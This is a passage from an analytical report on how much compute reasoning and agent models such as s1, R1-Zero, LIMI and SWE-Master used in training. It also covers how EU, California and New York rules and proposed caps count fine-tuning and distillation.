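At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $295,000. The figures are approximate, since the paper also describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours. The total leaves out the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. Those experiments gave the team the confidence to attempt the run with the full-sized model, so they belong in any count of total compute.

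The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but about the same peak speed for this work. R1-Zero's training therefore used at most about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and probably much less, because generating text keeps chips well below their peak. It used about 14,600 times as many GPU-hours as s1's final run.

That gap comes mainly from the GPU time each attempt took. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, only about 2.6 times as many as a full one-problem run. But DeepSeek's model was far larger and its answers could be at least ten times as long, so each attempt took an average of 69 seconds of GPU time, including the learning that followed. The GPU-hours that s1 spent on its final run would have been enough for about 360 of these attempts.

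Even this was small next to the training of DeepSeek-V3, whose base version was the starting point for R1-Zero. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for V3's full training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.6% as many GPU-hours. Adding the GPU-hours for R1 and its fine-tuning data raises that to 5.3%.

A few months earlier, the last stage of training for the largest Tülu 3 model had taken less than 0.05% of its base model's pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore used much more compute than earlier post-training, although still a small part of the total. These figures describe models from late 2024 and early 2025, so they cannot establish how developers divide their compute now, particularly since developers that find reinforcement learning worthwhile have a reason to do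 more of it.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several smaller projects, which fall between those of s1 and DeepSeek. The creators of the DeepScaleR problem collection trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 3,800 A100-hours for about $4,500. STILL-3 took an estimated 1,200 A100-hours, and Open-RS3 took 96 hours on the slower A40. All three projects started from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so these figures exclude R1's training and the 800,000 examples it supplied.

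Some published comparisons rely on estimates. Open-Reasoner-Zero does not report its training time, so *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* infers the GPU-hours from the project's published settings. For PRIME-Zero, it multiplies the reported time per step by the number of steps. A twofold difference between such projects may therefore mean little.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a model to research questions by searching for information, using 3 GPU-hours of SFT and 750 of reinforcement learning. The total cost was about $1,700, including $180 for calls to other models, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier system, DR Tulu. *DEEPRUBRIC* attributes the saving to more detailed rewards, which let training finish in 140 steps instead of 1,900.

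The three hours of fine-tuning account for less than 1% of this model's GPU-hours. But GPU-hours can overstate the computation in training that uses a search tool, because the chips may have to wait for results. *DEEPRUBRIC* therefore also counts updates and attempts, which don't depend on the tool's speed. Its model used 13.6 times fewer updates than DR Tulu but only 6.8 times fewer attempts.

### Doing without a teacher

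R1-Zero developed its own ways of reasoning through trial and error, without reasoning traces from a teacher model. A model can therefore learn to produce long, effective reasoning without a stronger teacher, although training must start from a strong base model.

Even R1-Zero may not be fully independent of other models. Web pages increasingly contain answers written by language models, so a base model can learn from other models during pretraining without anyone intending it. R1-Zero shows only that a developer can do without a teacher model during post-training.

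R1-Zero was trained without a teacher, and its reinforcement learning took 3.6% of the GPU-hours used to train its base model. The final training run for s1, which did have a teacher, took about 0.0003% of its base model's pretraining compute. Relative to the model it started from, R1-Zero therefore used roughly 12,000 times as much compute as s1.

This ratio probably exaggerates the value of a teacher. R1-Zero scored 28 points higher than s1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek was trying to build the best model it could, so it had no reason to stop at s1's level. A run designed to match s1 with as little compute as possible might need far less than R1-Zero did. One-problem training also works without a teacher, but most of its gain came from better formatting, so it is a poor guide to how much compute such a run would need.

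The cost of training without a teacher matters because developers can try to stop others from copying their models. A company that offers a model only through its own service can refuse customers, look for suspicious patterns of use or hide the reasoning traces. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason. A team could still collect o1's final answers, but it could not copy the traces as the s1 team copied Gemini's.

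Such restrictions protect only the models that a company keeps under its control. DeepSeek released R1's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and generate as many traces as they like. Alibaba did the same with QwQ-32B, the teacher that Jin and colleagues chose. Neither company can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. Hiding the traces of newer closed models can keep their improvements from spreading this way, but the reasoning ability of the open models remains available.

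### From seven GPU-hours to five million

s1.1 used R1 as its teacher, so DeepSeek's figures make it possible to estimate its total compute. The next table adds one group of inputs at a time. It treats H100-hours and H800-hours as equal and assumes that s1.1's final run took 7 hours, like s1's. Its second and third rows use the estimates for s1 because s1.1 trained on the same questions.

| What the count includes | Cumulative GPU-hours |
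|---|---|
| The final fine-tuning run | 7 |
| Writing and choosing the examples | 70 |
| The comparison runs in the s1 paper | 490 |
| R1-Zero, R1 and R1's fine-tuning data | 148,000 |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 million |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 million |

The last figure is about 770,000 times the first. It still leaves out Alibaba's post-training of the Qwen model, DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, and the training of Gemini and Claude.

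Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their models for many other purposes, and thousands of later projects can use them without repeating the work, so it would be wrong to attribute all five million hours to s1.1. Dividing the hours among all those users would make each one's share small, but no one knows in advance how many there will be. The total is more useful for estimating the compute needed to create the ability from nothing. A developer without access to Qwen, R1 or anything comparable would need compute on the scale of the lower rows.

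Someone starting today would not have to repeat most of that work. The s1 team released its examples and code, so another group can skip the selection and run only the 7 GPU-hours of training. It could also download the finished model and do no training at all. A rule that counts only new training would therefore miss nearly all the compute behind s1.1, even if it measured the final run perfectly.

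## Whether small datasets can produce agents

The models in the experiments described so far answered a question and stopped, but an agent often has to act dozens of times before anyone can judge the result. In 2025, researchers inspired by s1 and LIMO claimed that models can also learn to do this from very few examples, in one case 78. The models they trained could already act as agents to some extent, so the scores before training matter even more here than they did for reasoning.

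### What an agent has to do

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model combined with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The harness, also called a scaffold, gives the model a task and a list of actions. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an action, such as a command to search a folder. The harness carries out the action and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing again. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

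An agent that fixes a software bug has to pick the right tool and give it the right file name. It has to find the one line that matters in a long error message, notice when its fix has broken something else, remember after fifty commands what the user asked for, and stop when the work is done. Xu and colleagues group these abilities into five families, of which reasoning and decision-making is one. The others are understanding the environment, planning, carrying out actions while keeping track of the situation, and checking results and recovering from errors. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists separate measures for several of these abilities, including how often an agent selects the right tool, recovers from a failure or gets stuck in a loop, none of which an AIME score measures.

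Agents are trained on trajectories, which are complete records of the reasoning, actions and tool outputs from one attempt at a task. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), most projects since 2023 have trained a weaker model to imitate the trajectories of a stronger one, which is distillation extended to include actions.

### Errors over a long task

If any failure ruins the task, the chances for each step multiply, as they do in a long AIME solution. With probability p per step, the chance of completing n steps is

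$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task about 90% of the time. The success rate more than doubles because of a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which a test of single answers would hardly detect.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, the chance becomes

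$$P = \big[1 - e(1-r)\big]^n$$

Learning to recover from errors can help an agent as much as learning to make fewer of them. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten reaches the same 90% success rate as one that makes an error on 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

Realistic agent tasks can be long. The 138 tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026) take an average of 90 tool calls and about a million tokens. If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent needs 99.2% reliability per step to complete 90 steps half the time.

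Real steps are neither independent nor equally important, so the formula is only a guide. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains software agents, found that success rates fell steadily as attempts got longer. But harder tasks also take more steps, and the researchers attribute the decline to both task difficulty and the clutter that builds up in a long attempt.

The reasoning results may not carry over directly to agents. On hard AIME questions, larger datasets seemed to help mainly by making models more reliable, and agents need to be reliable over many more steps.

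### LIMI's 78 trajectories

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for small datasets. It came from the group behind LIMO, and its name stands for "less is more for intelligent agency". The paper reports that GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, scored 73.5% on AgencyBench after fine-tuning on 78 trajectories.

The team collected 60 of the 78 tasks from the work of professional developers and researchers. For the rest, it took changes that programmers had submitted to 100 popular software projects and had GPT-5 turn each into a request that a user might make. Four doctoral students checked these requests, and the team chose 18 from the several thousand that were usable.

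The students then worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5, using a command-line program called SII CLI that gives a model access to files, code and search tools. They repeated each task until it succeeded and recorded the whole exchange, including their own feedback. The trajectories therefore contain some human guidance as well as the work of a strong model.

LIMI's trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest is 152,000. They total about 3.3 million tokens, about 70% of the 4.7 million in s1's thousand examples, even though LIMI used far fewer examples. Each trajectory also contains many separate decisions.

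AgencyBench then had ten tasks, each with several parts, such as building a chat program or answering questions about basketball players' careers. An agent had up to three rounds to complete each request. The score is the average of the share of requirements met in the first round, the share of requests completed within three rounds, and a measure of the number of unused rounds.

| Model | Agent examples added by the team | AgencyBench score |
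|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0 | 45.1 |
| GLM-4.5, trained on CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 |
| GLM-4.5, trained on AFM web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| GLM-4.5, trained on AFM code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 |
| GLM-4.5, trained on LIMI's data | 78 | 73.5 |

GLM-4.5 was already the best agent among the models compared without further training. Its developers had presented it as a model for "agentic, reasoning, and coding" work. Xiao and colleagues cite its 90.6% success rate at calling tools and say that its training relied heavily on large-scale synthetic data. LIMI's 78 examples added 28.4 points on top of that earlier training.

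The paper's claim to beat a dataset 128 times larger refers to the 10,000 code-agent examples. Its "53.7% improvement" over that dataset is relative; the scores differ by 25.7 points. Fine-tuning on two of the three rival datasets made GLM-4.5 worse, and the smallest of the three lowered its score the most, so the number of examples can't explain the pattern.

A better explanation is how closely the data matched the test. Xiao and colleagues collected LIMI's trajectories in SII CLI and ran AgencyBench in the same program, so their model was trained with the same tools it used in the test. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the training of another open model, reports that mismatched formats for tool calls substantially reduce an agent's performance, and that a model fine-tuned only on agent data uses its tools less well than one trained on a mix of agent data and general examples. Either problem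 could have affected the rival datasets. Training on larger samples from LIMI's own pool of several thousand requests would have been a fairer test of whether quantity helps.

### LIMI's test and its training data

LIMI and AgencyBench share many authors, and some of LIMI's training material is close to the test. The team drew a substantial share of its research tasks from academic papers, including two by its own members. One of those two is about DynToM, a dataset on how people's mental states change, and the other is about finding datasets on request. In one AgencyBench task, the agent has to compare models on DynToM, and in another it has to find datasets on Hugging Face. LIMI's example of a user request, a project to build the board game Gomoku, is also an AgencyBench task.

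This evidence does not prove that the model trained on the test tasks. The Gomoku example may come from the benchmark rather than the training set. But because there are only ten test tasks, training on tasks similar to two or three of them could account for a large part of a 28-point gain.

LIMI's lead over GLM-4.5 is much smaller on tests made by other groups. Xiao and colleagues report averages of 57.2% for LIMI and 43.0% for GLM-4.5 on "generalization benchmarks", but these include the AgencyBench scores. On the other seven scores, which cover customer service, programming and scientific computing, LIMI averages 45.6% and GLM-4.5 averages 42.1%. When the team ran the same tests without SII CLI, the averages were 50.0% and 48.7%. In those runs, LIMI scored eight points higher than GLM-4.5 on simulated requests from an airline's customers, but 3.5 points lower on requests to a retailer.

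The smaller GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, went from 17.0% to 34.3% on AgencyBench after the same training. Its score doubled but was still below what the larger model scored without the added examples. LIMI's data clearly helped both models on this benchmark, but there is little evidence that they became better agents in general.

### PC Agent-E's 312 demonstrations

A few months earlier, He, Jin and Liu (*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, 2025) trained an agent to operate Windows by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Two people recorded 312 tasks in a day, about three minutes each. The resulting model, PC Agent-E, started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can read images.

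The recordings contained actions but no reasons for them, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning behind each action. The team then showed Claude the situation at every step and collected nine alternative actions, each with its own reasoning. This turned 312 demonstrations into 27,000 training examples, nine-tenths of which contain an action chosen by Claude. Training for two passes over these examples took about five hours on 32 GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours.

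The main test had 141 tasks in common Windows programs. The researchers adapted it from an existing benchmark, repairing faulty scoring and removing impossible tasks, on which an agent earned full marks just by declaring failure.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before training | 14.9 |
| Trained on the human demonstrations only | 17.2 |
| Trained on 3,120 complete attempts by Claude | 26.2 |
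| PC Agent-E | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.6 |

The human demonstrations alone added 2.3 points, or about three tasks, so nearly all the improvement depended on the teacher. The figure of 312 trajectories is accurate for the human labour but understates the amount of training data. PC Agent-E's gain of 21 points over its starting model is about four standard errors, and its lead over Claude is less than one standard error.

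When Claude attempts a whole task, it can make a mistake early, and the rest of the attempt then trains the student to act in a situation it should have avoided. In PC Agent-E's data, Claude instead suggests one action at a time, always from a situation that a person reached correctly, so errors don't compound in the training data. This method also took 3 hours instead of 900, because Claude did not have to operate a real computer.

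He and colleagues read 50 tasks that the model had learned to complete. The model's gains came mainly from better planning, including checking and correcting its own actions. They saw no clear improvement in its knowledge of the programs or in how accurately it clicked. Their 7-billion-parameter model was weak at both, and its score rose only from 5.0% to 6.4%, a difference of two tasks. This fits the view that a small dataset mainly brings out what a model can already do.

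The agent also did not learn from its training when to stop. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 30 increased its score from 26.9% to 36.0%, but raising it to 50 reduced the score to 31.4%. The agent often failed to detect that it had finished, so it continued and undid its own work. More than 90% of the demonstrations had 15 steps or fewer, so they included few examples of a long task ending.

On OSWorld, a test that other researchers built for Linux, the model completed 10.9% of feasible tasks, up from 4.4%. Some of what it learned therefore carried over, but it still failed about nine in ten of these tasks.

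### Software agents and larger datasets

In SWE-Master, Song and colleagues began training with a much weaker agent, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which could write code but resolved only 6.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real issues from Python projects. The agent has to find and fix the fault, and the fix counts only if it passes all of the project's tests for that issue.

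The training trajectories came from two open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. They made 3 to 12 attempts at each of about 27,700 issues, and about 53,000 attempts succeeded. The team removed attempts that were too long or badly formatted. It also dropped issues that the models always or never solved, which raised the final score from 54.2% to 57.8%.

As the number of samples grew from 0 to 60,000, the share of issues resolved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The increase was roughly logarithmic up to 48,000 samples, then began to level off. The average number of steps the models needed also fell, from about 115 at the start of the curve to 94 with the full dataset.

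The 60,000 samples probably include repeats. The paper's breakdown of the filtered data adds up to 12,567 trajectories, and the team trained on them for five passes, which makes about 63,000 samples. If the curve counts repeats, it levels off partly because the model gains less from seeing the same examples again. Even without repeats, the dataset is about 160 times the size of LIMI's.

SWE-Gym, an earlier project, trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on fewer than 500 successful trajectories and gained 14 points on SWE-bench Verified, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026). Song and colleagues list its final score as 20.6%, so the training more than tripled the success rate, but the agent still failed about four in five tasks. SWE-Master gained more than three times as many points, although it also used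 newer teacher models and a different harness.

Reinforcement learning then raised SWE-Master's score from 57.8% to 61.4%. Early in that stage, about 20% of attempts hit a limit on steps, time or text before the agent submitted anything. In nearly a quarter of those, the agent had already fixed the problem but kept testing. PC Agent-E also had trouble stopping when a task was finished.

Training on a larger dataset can still take relatively little compute. If all 60,000 samples were different, each had the maximum length of 80,000 tokens, and the team made five passes, supervised fine-tuning would have taken about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 0.13% of the estimate for pretraining Qwen2.5-32B, and the true figure is probably several times smaller. These fine-tuning figures exclude the compute used for the teachers' attempts and for reinforcement learning.

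### Agents without any further training

A capable model may need only a prompt and a tool loop to act as an agent, with no training by the user. One of the simplest harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model write a single line of terminal commands in each reply, then runs it and returns the output. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), by the CodeArts Model Team, gives scores for several models that used this loop on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 76.8% of the issues and the open model MiniMax M2.5 resolved 73.8%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct resolved 9.0%. Because the loop was the same, most of the difference must come from how the developers built the models.

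The team also tested whether "less is more" applies to software agents by fine-tuning four models on 752 Python trajectories. The team's method, STITCH, discards unpromising trajectories, has another model score sections of the rest, and trains only on the sections that contain useful reasoning or actions. The table compares STITCH with ordinary fine-tuning on successful trajectories, by percentage of issues resolved with mini-SWE-agent.

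| Starting model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |

The weakest model gained almost 17 points, and the two strongest gained about two each, which is within the noise on 500 issues. Part of the large gain came because the Qwen model was much more likely after training to write commands that ran and to submit its work at the end.

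Changing the harness can have as large an effect as fine-tuning. Song and colleagues list a score of 51.6% for the same Qwen model, without this training, in a harness called OpenHands. That is higher than the 43.4% it reached in mini-SWE-agent after training on the 752 trajectories. The scores come from different papers, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the model evidently could already resolve many of these issues and was struggling with the format of mini-SWE-agent's simpler loop. In Java, where the CodeArts team ran both harnesses itself, changing the harness raised MiniMax M2.5 from 22.7% to 37.5%. Fine-tuning on 391 trajectories then added six points.

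Small datasets helped a strong model more when the programming language was unfamiliar. ArkTS is a language Huawei developed for its HarmonyOS system, and little public code is written in it. Training GLM-4.7 on 924 trajectories raised the share of its ArkTS applications that compiled from 42.8% to 61.3%, and the share that also appeared to do what the user had asked from 31.5% to 44.1%. The researchers wrote the test themselves and had another model judge screenshots of the results.

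Building a good harness also takes skill. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to build customer-service agents from a company's records, existing code and access to a client. Agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while a reference agent written by experts passed 82.2%. The gap reflects more than the quality of the harness, because much of the task is working out the company's rules. Still, the result shows that a strong model and a set of tools are not always enough to produce a reliable agent.

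### Agent trajectories in mid-training

Some developers now train models to act as agents before post-training begins. They add a stage called mid-training, which continues pretraining on a more selective mixture of text, and include agent trajectories in that mixture.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), by IQuest Research, describes training an open model with 320 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. The developers say that suitable agent trajectories are scarce and cover a limited range of tasks, so they turned code repositories into more than a million small, self-contained tasks that a computer can run and check. They had an agent attempt each task and kept the complete, valid trajectories for mid-training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on agent tasks followed.

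Pretraining and mid-training together used 29 trillion tokens. If the developers had kept a million trajectories of LIMI's average length, these would contain about 42 billion tokens. That would be only 0.15% of the training text, but nearly 13,000 times as much agent data as LIMI used. Both figures could be very different, depending on how many trajectories the developers kept and how long they were.

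A model that has been through mid-training of this kind may still count as a base model, but fine-tuning it on a few hundred trajectories would show only that it needs little further training. PC Agent-E and the CodeArts experiments, like s1 and LIMO, started from post-trained models rather than base models.

### Improving an agent and making one

There is good evidence that small datasets can improve existing agents. Several research groups have reported gains in computer use and software repair, although the largest gain, LIMI's, was measured on a ten-task test that overlaps with LIMI's training material. Training on a few hundred trajectories seems to work best when the model has the subject knowledge but plans badly, mishandles the tool format or leaves tasks unfinished.

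There is much less evidence that a few hundred trajectories can turn a model that could hardly act into a competent agent. SWE-Gym came closest, and its agent resolved about one issue in five. SWE-Master raised the share of issues resolved from 6.2% to more than 50%, but it needed thousands of trajectories from strong teachers, and its starting model had already been trained extensively in code and in following instructions. Both experiments started with models that had already learned something relevant to acting.

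For a limit on training compute, however, the number of examples matters less than the compute needed to train on them. SWE-Master's fine-tuning dataset was much larger than LIMI's, but training on it still took only a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Turning a capable coding model into an agent can therefore take little compute, even if LIMI's 78 examples are far too few.

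## How existing rules and proposals count fine-tuning

s1's final training run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, on top of roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining the model it started from. Most rules on AI training either add such a run to the pretraining total or ignore it until it reaches a set share of that total. The laws in the European Union, California and New York use compute thresholds, which trigger duties such as testing a model and reporting on its risks. A developer that crosses a threshold may continue training. A compute cap would forbid the training itself, and so far caps exist only as proposals.

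### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that this is a cumulative total. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, the total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

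The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It appears to have left the 10²⁵ threshold in place, since *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as in force that September.

s1's run barely changes the total for Qwen2.5-32B, which stays at roughly a third of the threshold. Writing the example solutions would also count, as synthetic data, but that compute is too small to matter either. It is less clear whether the training of the teacher model counts. Pistillo and Villalobos find that the Act does not settle this when the teacher is itself below the threshold. For s1.1 the answer makes no difference. The 5.4 million GPU-hours behind it, including the training of both Qwen and DeepSeek's models, come to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below 10²⁵.

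The Act's duties fall on a model's provider, and a group that fine-tunes another company's model does not automatically become one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the group becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning will stay below that threshold.

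For Qwen2.5-32B, a third of the original compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute used in s1's fine-tuning run. Even large-scale reinforcement learning can stay well below the one-third threshold. The training that turned DeepSeek's model into R1 took 5.3% of the original GPU-hours, so another company could have done all of it with about a sixth of the compute needed to become a provider.

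According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. In s1, fine-tuning raised the model's AIME score by 23 points with a few millionths of the original compute, which shows that compute can be a poor measure of how much a model's capabilities have changed.

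If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is 3,300 times the compute used to fine-tune s1. This fallback would not have applied to s1, because Alibaba published enough about Qwen2.5 to estimate its pretraining compute.

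The one-third rule also allows more compute for modifications when the original model used more compute in training. Someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could add 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without exceeding the threshold. That is more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk.

If a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, training data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the obligations for such models.

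The rule applies only to outside modifiers. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat fine-tuning by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. If Alibaba had done s1's fine-tuning run itself, the run would have added to Qwen's cumulative compute without creating a new model.

The Commission's guidelines may have changed since their publication on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which is probably an error but could refer to a revised edition.

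### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The s1 model used about 3% of that amount, nearly all of it in Alibaba's pretraining.

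Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report for each model they release, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

If a small team fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10¹⁹ FLOP, the result still counts as a frontier model, because its total includes the compute from the original training. But the team is probably not a "frontier developer", which the law defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, the team's own compute is ten million times too small.

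By contrast, even a tiny fine-tuning run by the original developer could create a new reporting duty under SB 53. The law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model and sets no minimum compute for the modification. Large developers must explain in their published plans how they decide when a modification is substantial. The law leaves much of that judgement to the company, which could treat a fine-tuning run on a thousand examples as substantial if it changed the model's abilities enough.

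New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the 2025 bill, also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier article and replaced it. The new article defines a frontier model in the same terms as California's law, and the definition does not mention distillation.

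New York's governor signed the RAISE Act amendment on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that it was enacted. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). From then, a distilled model will count only if its own training, including later fine-tuning, exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

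The removed clause would not have covered s1 or similar models. At $2 per GPU-hour, its $5 million threshold equals 2.5 million GPU-hours, about as many as it would take to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. The clause targeted companies that build large new models from a frontier model's outputs, and the amended law no longer singles them out.

Under the amended act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and a developer that files and pays can train a model of any size.

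California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier, which its threshold might miss, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

### The fine-tuning loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their analysis when a US executive order still required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could therefore pretrain a model to just under the threshold, continue training it on general data, and call the second stage fine-tuning. Each stage would be below the threshold, but the total would exceed it.

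The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, and the EU and California both count fine-tuning towards the total. The loophole still matters for any new rule, because including every small run would cover more models than a regulator could realistically track. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning is extremely common and typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

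One proposal would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several combined. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tuned with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as having used 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cross the American threshold. The developer would also have to report once its fine-tuning passed 15%.

The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's training compute to its loss. In the study they used, loss varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they looked for a 2% improvement to be confident that it was real. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.15, the required increase is

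$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

This is a reasonable way to detect pretraining under another name, since 15% more general training should measurably improve general ability, but it would miss s1, which would have needed about 50,000 times as much compute to reach 15%. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that there may be exceptions, citing a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute, which is still a far larger share than s1 used.

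California had earlier considered a fixed threshold for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That is three million times the compute used in s1's run. Unlike the EU's threshold, California's would not have risen with the size of the original model, but it was set at the scale of a frontier training run.

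Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of about ten, and they recommend that regulators adjust the compute count to reflect this. Ten is an upper limit, since their chart shows the best distilled models matching others with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

The effect on s1 depends on whether the regulator multiplies the fine-tuning compute or the model's total compute. Ten times the fine-tuning compute is 10²⁰ FLOP, too little to change how s1 is regulated, while ten times the total is 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold. Multiplying the total would be hard to justify, because almost all of it is Alibaba's pretraining, and s1's teacher model did not reduce the compute used for that.

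### Proposals to forbid training

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting training to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which anyone may run a system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. He thinks compute suits a hard limit because it is measurable and depends on chips that very few companies can make. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that companies should build AI tools that lack at least one of the three. He also proposes strict legal liability for systems that combine all three, so his plan does not rely on the compute limits alone to restrict agents.

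Aguirre's training cap is ten times the threshold in California and New York. s1 would be legal under that cap whether the count covered only the fine-tuning run or Qwen's pretraining too.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed much lower limits in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The separate limit on post-training matters because many models above 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, including Qwen2.5-32B, and a ban on training new ones would not stop anyone from improving them.

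R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the largest published reasoning run of early 2025, used at most about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and probably much less, so the limit is near the scale of that run. The limit is 10,000 times the compute used in s1's run.

A third proposal would build the limit into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof caps that automatically stop computation once it reaches a set total. Ansari judges that counting operations securely on the chip still requires research and development. According to the same survey, the EU, US and UK approaches currently rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

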